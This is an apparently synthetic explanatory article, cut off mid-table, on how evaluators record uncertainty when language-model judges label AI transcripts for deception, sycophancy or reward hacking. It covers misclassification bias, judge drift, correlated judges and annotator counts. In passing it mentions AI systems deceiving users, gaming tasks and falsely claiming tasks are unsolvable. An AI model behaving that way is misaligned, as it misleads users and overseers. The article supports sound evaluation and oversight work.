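# Recording annotator counts, agreement and confidence intervals with automated behavioural labels

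## What is an automated behavioural label, and what should be recorded with it?

An automated behavioural label is a category or score that a language model assigns to a transcript of another AI system. It records whether, or how strongly, the transcript shows a named behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose). The model that assigns the label is called the judge, and it works from a written rubric. A person who does the same job is called an annotator. Evaluators combine the labels to make claims such as "this model deceives users in 12% of conversations".

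Evaluators began using automated judges because there was too much for people to read. Anthropic, the AI developer whose researchers built the first version of the auditing tool Petri, argues that there are far more behaviours worth testing than people can test by hand. Petri's launch demonstration covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. The British government's AI Security Institute and the software group Meridian Labs built a transcript reader called Inspect Scout. According to the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can work through thousands of transcripts in parallel.

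Researchers who label text by hand have had rules for doing so for decades. Two or more people label the same items independently, and the study reports how far they agreed, usually with an agreement coefficient, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. The best known, Cohen's kappa, dates from 1960. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, a position paper on labelling in software engineering research, argue that a labelling model is a measurement instrument and needs the same checks. They find that some studies report only raw accuracy, and that prompts and model versions often go unreported. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, observe that evaluations that use a model as a judge typically report one percentage and no confidence interval. This omission matters more with a model than with a team of coders, because one model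 may label every item while people check only a few dozen, so a single misreading of the rubric can affect the whole data set.

### From a transcript to a rate

A transcript is the record of one conversation or one attempt at a task. It holds the instructions the model received, its replies, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes its written reasoning.

The rubric sets out what the judge should look for. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to define every category and give examples of what does and does not belong in it. Their rubric for refusals has four categories: an earnest attempt, a partial refusal that still makes progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. While checking the judge's output, they noticed that some models dropped a task and claimed that nobody could solve it,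 so they rewrote the definition of avoidance to include this behaviour. Such a change can move an unchanged transcript to another category.

The judge then returns a score. In Petri, it scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 and justifies the score by citing particular messages (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). Calculating a rate requires turning each score into a yes or a no. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, counts the behaviour as present at a score of 7 or higher, and the rate is the share of conversations that reach 7. This threshold loses information, because the rate no longer distinguishes a 7 from a 10 or a 1 from a 6. Lowering the threshold to 6 would either raise the rate or leave it unchanged.

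If a judge reads 1,000 transcripts from one model and flags 120 as deceptive, the naive rate is 12%. This is the share of transcripts flagged, with no correction for the judge's errors.

### How often the judge is wrong

Nobody can learn the judge's error rate from the judge's labels alone. Some person has to read transcripts too. The reference label is the human label against which the judge's label counts as right or wrong. It may come from one annotator, or from several annotators whose disagreements someone has settled. The items that carry both a judge's label and a reference label make up the calibration set. (The word "calibration" has a second use in this literature: a judge that attaches probabilities to its labels is well calibrated if its 80% labels turn out right about 80% of the time. A calibration set requires no such probabilities.)

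The calibration set yields two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly deceptive transcripts that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of truly non-deceptive transcripts that the judge leaves unflagged. Here "truly" means "according to the reference label". Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, and that 100 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. On average its labels then fall out like this:

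| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who has only the judge's labels sees the bottom row. The 45 false flags outnumber the 25 misses, so the naive rate comes out at 12% when the true rate is 10%. Lee and colleagues give the general relation. With θ for the true rate,

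expected naive rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.12.

Lee and colleagues assume that annotators either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they treat the outcome as the truth. This assumption is reasonable for "did the tool call succeed?" but much less so for "was this deceptive?", where careful readers may disagree. In such cases, a judge's sensitivity is only as meaningful as the human labels it is measured against.

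A judge's error rates can also depend on the transcripts it labels, and according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), an evaluator cannot in general carry them over from one agent to another. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 75% on short customer-service chats may have a different sensitivity on long coding sessions.

### Sampling error and measurement error

The 12% can be off for two unrelated reasons.

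Sampling error comes from which transcripts happened to be in the sample. Another 1,000 conversations with the same model might have produced 108 flags, or 131. Under the usual approximation for a proportion, the 95% confidence interval around 12% runs from about 10% to 14%. This interval is for the share of conversations that *the judge would flag* if it read many more of them.

Measurement error comes from the judge mislabelling transcripts it has read, and a larger sample does not reduce it. With 100,000 transcripts and 12,000 flags, the same calculation gives an interval from 11.8% to 12.2%. The true rate in the example is still 10%, which the interval from 1,000 transcripts just about reached. The new interval looks far more precise but misses the true rate by a wide margin. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that sampling more tasks reduces the variance from a finite sample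 but does not remove systematic distortion by the judge.

Using human labels alone avoids the judge's errors but leaves a wide confidence interval. If annotators label a further 200 random transcripts from the same source and find 20 deceptive ones, their estimate is 10%, with an interval of about four percentage points on either side. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a classical measurement-error problem, in which the small set with human labels gives a noisy estimate and the large set with only judge labels gives a biased one.

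Scoring the same transcript repeatedly exposes the random part of a judge's measurement error. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. But a judge can be consistent and still wrong if it misapplies the rubric the same way every time, so checking whether its scores are right requires comparing them with reference labels.

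### One label, the judge, and the aggregate

Uncertainty can apply to a single label, to the judge's reliability as a measuring instrument, or to an aggregate, which is any figure computed from many labels. People often confuse these, especially when they ask for a "confidence interval" on every label.

A single flag has a probability of being wrong, but no confidence interval. By the reference standard, the transcript is either deceptive or it isn't, so there is no range of values for an interval to cover. In the table above, 75 of the 120 flags are correct, so a flag picked at random has a 37.5% probability of being wrong. For an unflagged transcript, the probability of a wrong label is 25 in 880, or just under 3%.

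These probabilities depend on how common the behaviour is, as well as on the judge. If a model deceives in only 1% of conversations, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, will on average flag seven or eight deceptive transcripts and about 50 harmless ones out of 1,000. Only about 13% of its flags will then be correct.

The score a judge gives with its label should not be read as this probability. A score of 7 out of 10 describes how strongly the behaviour shows, not a 70% chance that it is present. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking the judge to state its confidence explicitly to find unclear cases, but warn that models may be poor at estimating it.

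A confidence interval applies to a quantity estimated from a sample, such as the naive rate or the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling. If the judge flags 15 of the 20 deceptive transcripts in the set of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% interval is 53% to 89% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). If it clears 171 of the other 180, the interval for specificity is 91% to 97%. A calibration set of 200 transcripts can therefore give only a rough estimate of how often the judge catches deception, because so few of them are deceptive.

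### Four kinds of uncertainty metadata

Four pieces of information, together called uncertainty metadata, should be recorded with a label or an aggregate. The annotator count is the number of people, and separately the number of model judges, who contributed to it. Agreement is how consistently they gave the same items the same labels. The interval shows how far the figure could be from the value it estimates, given the sample size. The method is how each of these numbers was obtained. What goes into each part depends on the label or aggregate it describes.

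| | One label | The judge | The aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator count** | People and judges that labelled this transcript | People who labelled each item in the calibration set | Number of the 1,000 transcripts that a person also read |
| **Agreement** | How the votes split, for instance two to one | Judge against reference label; annotators against each other | No separate figure: it rests on the judge's |
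| **Interval** | None; a probability of error instead | Around sensitivity, specificity or an agreement coefficient | Around the 12%, with a note of which errors it covers |
| **Method** | Judge model, rubric version, score, threshold | How the evaluator chose the calibration items and settled disagreements | Formula for the interval; whether the rate is naive or corrected |

The entry for agreement has to state which two raters were compared, because annotators can agree with each other while the judge agrees with none of them, and two judges can make the same mistake. It also has to name the behaviour. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges' consistency varies across criteria, so good agreement on refusals is only weak evidence of good agreement on deception.

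Evaluators often leave out the method. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed 24 recent papers and found that the papers almost never presented the handling of ties, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" verdicts as a deliberate choice. Yet this choice changes the result. If the judge had flagged 120 of 1,000 transcripts and returned "cannot assess" on another 100, the rate would be 12% with those 100 in the denominator and 13.3% without them. Both figures are legitimate, but the first estimates the share of all transcripts that the judge flags, and the second estimates the share among those it assessed.

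The date of the run should be stored with the judge model's name because, as Imran and Zaman point out, a provider can update a model without changing its identifier. The rubric version should be stored too. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's documentation, warns that any change to the rubric between two runs invalidates the comparison, and tells users to rerun every side with the new wording. Without the rubric version, a later reader can't tell whether a rise in the deception rate from 12% to 15% came from the model being tested or from an edit to the definition of deception.

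## Why do aggregates mislead when the uncertainty of their labels is not recorded?

When an evaluator adds up a judge's labels, false flags raise the measured rate and misses lower it, but these errors cancel out only at one particular true rate. At any other true rate, the aggregate is off by an amount that depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A reader without those two figures can't tell how far off it is, or in which direction.

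### The misclassification identity

The formula for the naive rate given earlier adds up the flags from two groups of transcripts. On average the judge flags a share of the deceptive ones equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to 1 − specificity, its false-positive rate. With θ for the true rate:

naive rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives a form that is easier to reason with:

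naive rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

Here J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The formula describes a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate, which is the naive rate when the behaviour never occurs, and rises by J percentage points for each percentage point increase in the true rate. A perfect judge has a J of one and a line that starts at zero. If J is zero, the line is flat, and the naive rate is the same whether the model deceives in every conversation or in none.

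Lee and colleagues use the identity to find where the bias changes direction. The naive rate is too high whenever the true rate lies below

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

and too low above it. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the crossing point is 20%. If a behaviour is rarer than that, the judge's false flags outnumber its misses.

### Rare behaviours

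Suppose a model deceives in 2% of conversations and this judge reads 1,000 of them. It flags 16 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless ones. The naive rate is therefore 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of the 65 flags are false. If the model never deceived anyone, the judge would still flag about 50 transcripts, so a release rule requiring a naive rate below 3% would almost always reject an honest model.

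These error rates are not unusually bad. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real judge for safety violations, tested on 1,000 responses with trusted labels, of which 8.3% were violations. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85. It flagged 196 responses, of which only 63 (32%) were violations. Its naive violation rate would have been 19.6%, compared with the true 8.3%.

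Reading more transcripts only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The usual 95% interval around 6.5% runs from 5.0% to 8.0% with 1,000 transcripts and from 6.3% to 6.7% with 100,000, and neither contains the true rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues simulated the problem with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and whose specificity was 0.7. They were estimating the share of correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same. They tested 21 true rates between 0 and 100%, with 10,000 runs of 1,000 items for each. The 95% interval around the naive rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values. By their formula, this judge's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 75%, so an interval around the naive rate can only be right when the true rate is near 75%.

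### A change of judge that looks like a change of behaviour

An evaluator tests a model in spring and its successor in autumn. Both models deceive in 3% of conversations, but the judge changes between runs. Its sensitivity stays at 0.80, while its specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.90.

| Per 1,000 transcripts | Spring judge | Autumn judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts flagged (of 30) | 24 | 24 |
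| Harmless transcripts flagged (of 970) | 19 | 97 |
| Naive rate | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Usual 95% interval | 3.1% to 5.6% | 10.1% to 14.1% |
| True rate | 3% | 3% |

The intervals are far apart, so a standard significance test would show a significant rise in deception even though none occurred. Readers have reason to doubt the rise if the record includes the judge and its version. Otherwise, deception simply appears to have nearly tripled between two releases.

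The error can also hide a real change. If the looser judge came first and the stricter one second, the true rate could climb from 3% to about 13% while the naive rate stayed at 12.1%, and the evaluator would report no change.

A gap of eight points in specificity is plausible. Collot and colleagues compared the judge above with a second candidate on the same 1,000 responses. The second had a specificity of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 0.57, and it would have produced a figure of 11.6%, compared with 19.6% from the first.

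The judge's provider can also update it without notice. Imran and Zaman suggest keeping a fixed set of 50 to 100 items labelled by at least two experts, and rerunning the judge on them whenever the model version, prompt or decoding settings change. On 100 mostly harmless transcripts, the drop in specificity from 0.98 to 0.90 would raise the number of false flags from about two to about ten, which an evaluator would probably notice. A drop in sensitivity would be much harder to see, because at a true rate of 3% the set would contain only about three deceptive transcripts. The evaluator also would not know to rerun the check after an unannounced update, so they would have to run it with every batch.

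The prompt matters as well as the model. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft, held the text fixed and varied only the method. For most of their tests they showed models the same pair of business descriptions and asked which was better, usually drawing 20 answers per condition. Their headline is that such choices moved the outcome by 12 to 85 percentage points:

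| What changed | Shift in the choice between the two descriptions |
|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Restructured sentence, same intended meaning | 8 to 28 points, depending on the wording compared |
| "Better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | about 13 points |
| A famous backer's name instead of an unknown one | about 13 points |
| Role of activist instead of investor | 69 points |
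| Role of activist instead of founder | 85 points |

They also put the question to six models, which chose the first description between 15% and 100% of the time.

The largest of these numbers deserve the least weight here. Changing the role arguably changes the question, since an activist and a founder may reasonably prefer different businesses. Asking which is "better written" is a different question too. The restructured sentences and the backers' names are closer to changes an evaluator might make without thinking to record them, and they still moved the outcome by 8 to 28 points. One pair of texts isn't enough to estimate a typical effect, though, because a judge's choices will swing more when it finds the two options close than when the case is clear. The experiment shows that a small edit can matter a great deal, which is reason enough to store the exact prompt.

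### A real difference that shrinks

Even a judge whose error rates stay the same over time and across models distorts comparisons. Suppose model A deceives in 2% of conversations and model B in 4%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on both. The naive rates, meaning the share of conversations the judge flags, are 6.5% and 8.0%. Model B deceives twice as often as model A but appears to do so only about a quarter more often.

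The reason is in the second form of the identity. Both models' lines start at the same false-positive rate, which drops out on subtraction. What remains, as Collot and colleagues derive, is

naive difference = J × true difference

With a J of 0.75, a true difference of two points is measured as 1.5. Collot and colleagues therefore prefer the first of their two judges for comparing models, even though its naive rate was further from the truth. Its J was 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the second, so it preserved more of any real difference.

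The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 transcripts per model and perfect labels, the 95% interval for the difference between A and B would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. With this judge, it runs from about −0.8 to 3.8 points. The evaluator would report no significant difference, and would need roughly four times as many transcripts to detect the real one. A finding of no difference therefore depends on the judge as well as the models, and readers can't assess it without J.

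### Errors that depend on the model judged

The shrinkage formula holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. There are ordinary reasons why it might not. One model may write longer answers, or phrase its refusals in a way that the rubric's author didn't foresee, or resemble the judge in style. (Camuffo and colleagues list a preference for text like its own among the known biases of a labelling model.)

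If the judge's specificity on model A drops from 0.95 to 0.93 for the same two models, model A's naive rate rises to 8.5% while model B's stays at 8.0%, so the more honest model looks worse. Any drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points would reverse the ranking. The judge labels 93% of A's transcripts and 94% of B's correctly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Camuffo and colleagues, building on a result from econometrics, point out more generally that even labels with 95% accuracy can bias a comparison by any amount if the errors are related to what is being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data from the MMLU-Pro question set.

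An evaluator would struggle to rule out such a small gap. The 200 calibration transcripts in the earlier example gave a range of 91% to 97% for specificity, and 93% and 95% are both well within that range.

### How often the conclusions turn out wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors in labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 language models to perform 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science data sets, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label applied more often to one group of texts than to another, for instance whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. An evaluator who compares the deception rates of two models is running the same kind of test.

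Baumann and colleagues ran every test with human labels and again with a model's labels, and counted the second conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the first. These are the results for their best model overall and their worst:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
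| Average error in the size of correctly found differences | 41% | 77% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to the cases where human labels show no difference (first row) and the cases where they do (second and third rows together).

The shrinkage formula is consistent with the many missed differences but not with the false ones. If a model made the same errors on both groups of texts, tests on its labels would find a false difference in about 5% of cases, which was the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues found false differences in 8% of cases with purely random labels, and in 26% to 33% with labels from the 18 models. The most likely explanation is that the models' errors depended on the group. Borderline cases may account for some of the excess, since the rate of false differences approached 70% where the human labels had fallen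 just short of significance, but the rate was also high well away from the threshold.

High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict which tasks were risky, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Baumann and colleagues had dropped the items on which annotators disagreed, which left most of the tasks with a known agreement figure at perfect agreement.

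The study also suggests that the recorded "method" should include every prompt tried. In 94% of cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 68% of cases where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it. If an evaluator tries several prompts and records only the last one, readers cannot tell whether the result holds generally or only for that prompt.

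I would not carry the 31% over to a current judge of AI behaviour.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the texts were mostly short pieces such as tweets, news items and manifesto sentences, not long agent transcripts. The reference conclusions also rest on human labels, which may contain errors.

### Do rankings survive?

An evaluator might answer that it hardly matters whether a model deceives in 2% or 6.5% of conversations, as long as the models are ranked correctly.

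The identity supports this if one judge reads every model's transcripts with the same rubric and threshold, its sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model, and J is above zero. A higher true rate then gives a higher naive rate on average. Each sample also has to be large enough to distinguish the shrunken gaps from noise.

Collot and colleagues simulated this favourable case, in which a judge's errors are the same for every model. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with true rates between 1% and 50%, and each judge labelled 200 responses per model. The judge with the highest J on a separate labelled set ranked the models best in 75% of scenarios. The judge with the highest F1, which ignores correctly unflagged items, did so in 62%. The quality of a ranking therefore depends on the judge even when its errors are equal across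 models, and a record that includes J is a better guide to that quality than one that gives only F1.

Equal errors are the harder condition to meet. Lee and colleagues compared judges' labels with human votes for six chatbots and found that raw labels can distort the ranking. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero casts doubt on the assumption of equal errors, but the assumption may still be false if the interval includes zero. Fiedler warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their order.

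Even if J is the same for both models, the naive rates can rank them wrongly. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.93 on model A, and 0.80 and 0.95 on model B, so J is 0.75 for both. With true rates of 2% and 4%, the naive rates are again 8.5% and 8.0%, in the wrong order. This happens because the false-positive rate is 2 points higher on model A, while J times the true difference is only 1.5 points. Fiedler's checklist includes sensitivity and specificity alongside J, and this example shows why the record needs all three for each model. As a rough test for rare behaviours, the naive order can be trusted if the difference in false-positive rates is clearly smaller than J times the true difference.

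Rankings that combine several behaviours can be wrong even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose model A deceives in 10% of conversations and flatters in 2%, while model B deceives in 4% and flatters in 6%. Averaged over the two behaviours, A is worse, at 6% against 5%. If the judge has a J of 0.4 for deception and 0.8 for flattery, A's six-point excess in deception is measured as 2.4 points, and B's four-point excess in flattery as 3.2 points. B therefore looks worse by 0.4 points when the naive rates are averaged. The naive rates rank the models correctly on each behaviour, and the ranking is wrong only after averaging.

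## What exactly should an annotator count record?

A note of "five annotators" on the calibration set of 200 transcripts could mean that five people read every transcript, or that they divided the set so that each transcript had one reader. If the evaluator also counts models as annotators, it could mean five different judge models, or one judge model run five times.

| What happened | People per transcript | People in the pool | Transcripts with two or more human readers | Judge models | Calls per judge per transcript | Total labels |
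|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people read everything | 5 | 5 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Five people divided the set | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Five judges read everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One judge read everything five times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |

The evaluator can measure agreement only in the first design, where four readers can also outvote a fifth who makes a mistake. In the second, a person who misunderstood the rubric may have put the same error into 40 reference labels. Recording the five counts in the middle columns separately removes the ambiguity.

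Some published descriptions mix these counts up. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes the D3code data set as 4,554 items "each labeled for offensiveness by 4309 raters". Taken literally, that would be 19.6 million labels. The 4,309 people are the pool, and each labelled only some of the items. In DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings, the pool is 123 people, and all of them rated every conversation.

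The number of items with more than one annotator needs its own entry because it can be much smaller than the total. MT-Bench, a set of about 2,400 comparisons between chatbot answers, has between zero and five human labels per comparison. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) could use only 761 of those comparisons to measure how far the annotators agreed.

### Who labelled what

The size of the annotator pool matters because people carry their habits from one item to the next. An annotator who is quick to see deception will be quick to see it in all 40 transcripts they label, so those 40 labels are not independent.

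Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations to measure the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. They used real ratings to compare a model with a copy that had 30% of its responses altered at random. In one version they sampled annotators from DICES along with all their ratings, and in the other they sampled each conversation's ratings separately, regardless of who gave them. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 in the first version and 0.019 in the second, so ignoring identity made the evidence look stronger than it was. On a set of social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

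This kind of correction requires each label to have a persistent identifier, which can be a pseudonym, for the annotator who gave it. The identifiers also show how the evaluator divided the transcripts among annotators. If one annotator reads all of model A's transcripts and a stricter one reads all of model B's, the difference between the annotators will look like a difference between the models, and no later analysis can separate the two.

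### How much correlated raters add

A second rater helps only to the extent that they don't repeat the first rater's mistakes. To put a number on this, let a rater's error on an item be 1 if their label differs from the reference label and 0 if it matches. Let ρ be the average correlation between two raters' errors across the items. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average error of k raters has variance

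(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With n independent raters, the variance would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that k correlated ones are worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five raters with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent raters. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. Adding raters soon stops helping because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / ρ.

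| Number of raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.25 |

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, so the evaluator needs reference labels to calculate it. Two accurate judges give nearly identical labels because both are usually right, and this agreement doesn't make either of them redundant.

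Measured error correlations among model judges are high. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

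Counting each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge can inflate the count. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of ten judges, made up of five models with two prompts each, and found that it provided about 3.5 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so a new prompt added less than a new family would have. The record should therefore break down a count such as "21 judges" into models and prompts.

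Judges from different providers can still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The 95% interval for the correlation, 0.42 to 0.68, corresponds to between 1.3 and 1.6 judges. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because each mistake makes every correct judge look wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the correlation in their ten-judge panel. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad reference labels would matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

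Labels can be accurate even when the effective number of judges is low. The majority vote of those three judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones and was right on 91.5%. The effective number indicates only how much extra confidence the additional votes justify, so it cannot replace the judges' measured accuracy.

The clearest mistake evaluators make is counting every vote as a separate observation. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. The result was statistically significant when the votes were treated as 1,000 independent observations (z = 2.03), but not when each pair was counted once (z = 1.52). Results lost significance in this way in 28% of the samples they drew from one category of questions and 22% from another, but in at most 2% from two others. The record should therefore list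 the number of items separately from the number of votes, and an interval for a rate should be based on the number of items.

### Asking one judge several times

Repeated calls, like those in Bloom's check, show how consistent a judge is but cannot reveal an error it makes every time. Suppose a judge wrongly flags two harmless transcripts after five calls on each. On the first, it returns three flags and two clears, which would alert an evaluator. On the second, it misapplies the rubric the same way each time and returns five flags, so the label looks far more reliable even though it is just as wrong.

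Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| | Llama 3.1 (70B) | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, is a summary faithful to its article? | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
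| Alpha, which chatbot answer is better? | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on summaries, one run | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on summaries, majority of three runs | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Accuracy on summaries, random sampling off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |

On the chatbot comparisons, even the most consistent model gave the same answer in all three runs only 61% of the time. A single stored label would have hidden this inconsistency. Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 1 to 2.5 points by removing some of the random error, but most of the judges' errors remained.

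Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off random sampling hurts performance. Performance is clearly worse than with the majority vote, but at most 0.7 points worse than with a single run, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. More importantly for an evaluator, switching off sampling hides the judge's uncertainty about borderline items.

In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern, with models that were highly consistent but not reliably correct. They gave 1,350 financial news articles to 14 models, five times each, and asked whether the news would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Most models gave the same answer all five times on 88% to 98% of the articles, and the least consistent model did so on 76%. The models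 matched a news provider's own positive and negative tags 76% to 88% of the time, but every model performed at chance when its answers were compared with actual share price movements.

The task may be impossible, since the news may not determine the next day's price. If so, it is an even better illustration, because models' answers can be almost perfectly consistent even when the input doesn't determine the correct one.

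The number of calls requested can also differ from the number that produced a usable label. Some of the 14 models replied "neutral" or "unsure" when the only permitted answers were "positive" and "negative". If a judge returns two positives and three invalid replies, its agreement with itself is 100% when the evaluator drops the invalid replies and 40% under the stricter rule that Megahed and colleagues used. The record should therefore give both the number of calls requested and the number of valid labels received.

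Evaluators usually gain more from a second call if they use a different model. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 coding-agent transcripts for the severity of a failure. Averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated scores from one model, because repetition cancels a judge's random error but not its bias. However, some models made very similar errors. The correlation between errors was as high as 0.78 for two Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no such family pattern. By the formula above, two judges with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

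Apollo's transcripts are closer to behavioural evaluation than the other tasks in this section, but their reference scores came from a pipeline of models. Any mistake that the pipeline shares with the judges would not be counted as an error. The exact correlations are therefore uncertain, but they are a good reason to record each model by name and version, since "three judges" could mean three versions of one model family.

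### More items or more raters per item

An evaluator with money for 1,000 human labels can have people read 1,000 transcripts once each or 200 transcripts five times each. Reading 1,000 transcripts once is better for estimating a rate. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that the variance of an average is smallest when every label goes to a different item. Two labels on the same item both reflect that item's peculiarities, so the second adds less information than a label on a new item would.

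The formula for correlated raters shows how much the confidence interval can vary for the same number of labels. Suppose annotators flag 10% of transcripts and the correlation between two people's labels on the same transcript is 0.6. (This correlation is between labels, not errors, because the aim is now to estimate the share of transcripts that people flag.) With 1,000 transcripts each read by one annotator, the 95% interval is 1.9 percentage points on either side of 10%. With 200 transcripts each read by five annotators, it is 3.4 points on either side.

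When people read each transcript only once, the evaluator learns nothing about disagreement. A small overlap fixes this. If people read 800 transcripts once and 100 twice, the total is still 1,000 labels and the interval is still about 1.9 points on either side, but the evaluator can measure agreement on the 100 transcripts read twice.

Adding more items also doesn't reduce errors in the reference labels. If each annotator mislabels 10% of transcripts and their errors are independent, the majority label from three annotators is wrong on only 2.8%. If they all make the same errors, it is still wrong on 10%. Extra annotators are therefore most useful when they make different mistakes. When they all misread the rubric in the same way, making it clearer helps more.

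Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget when the aim is to tell two models apart. They simulated a model that answers the way people do and a slightly worse one, based on several real data sets. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that would reveal the difference, and the number of raters per item that gave the strongest result at that budget. The best division depended mainly on the measure:

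| Data set | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the full spread of labels |
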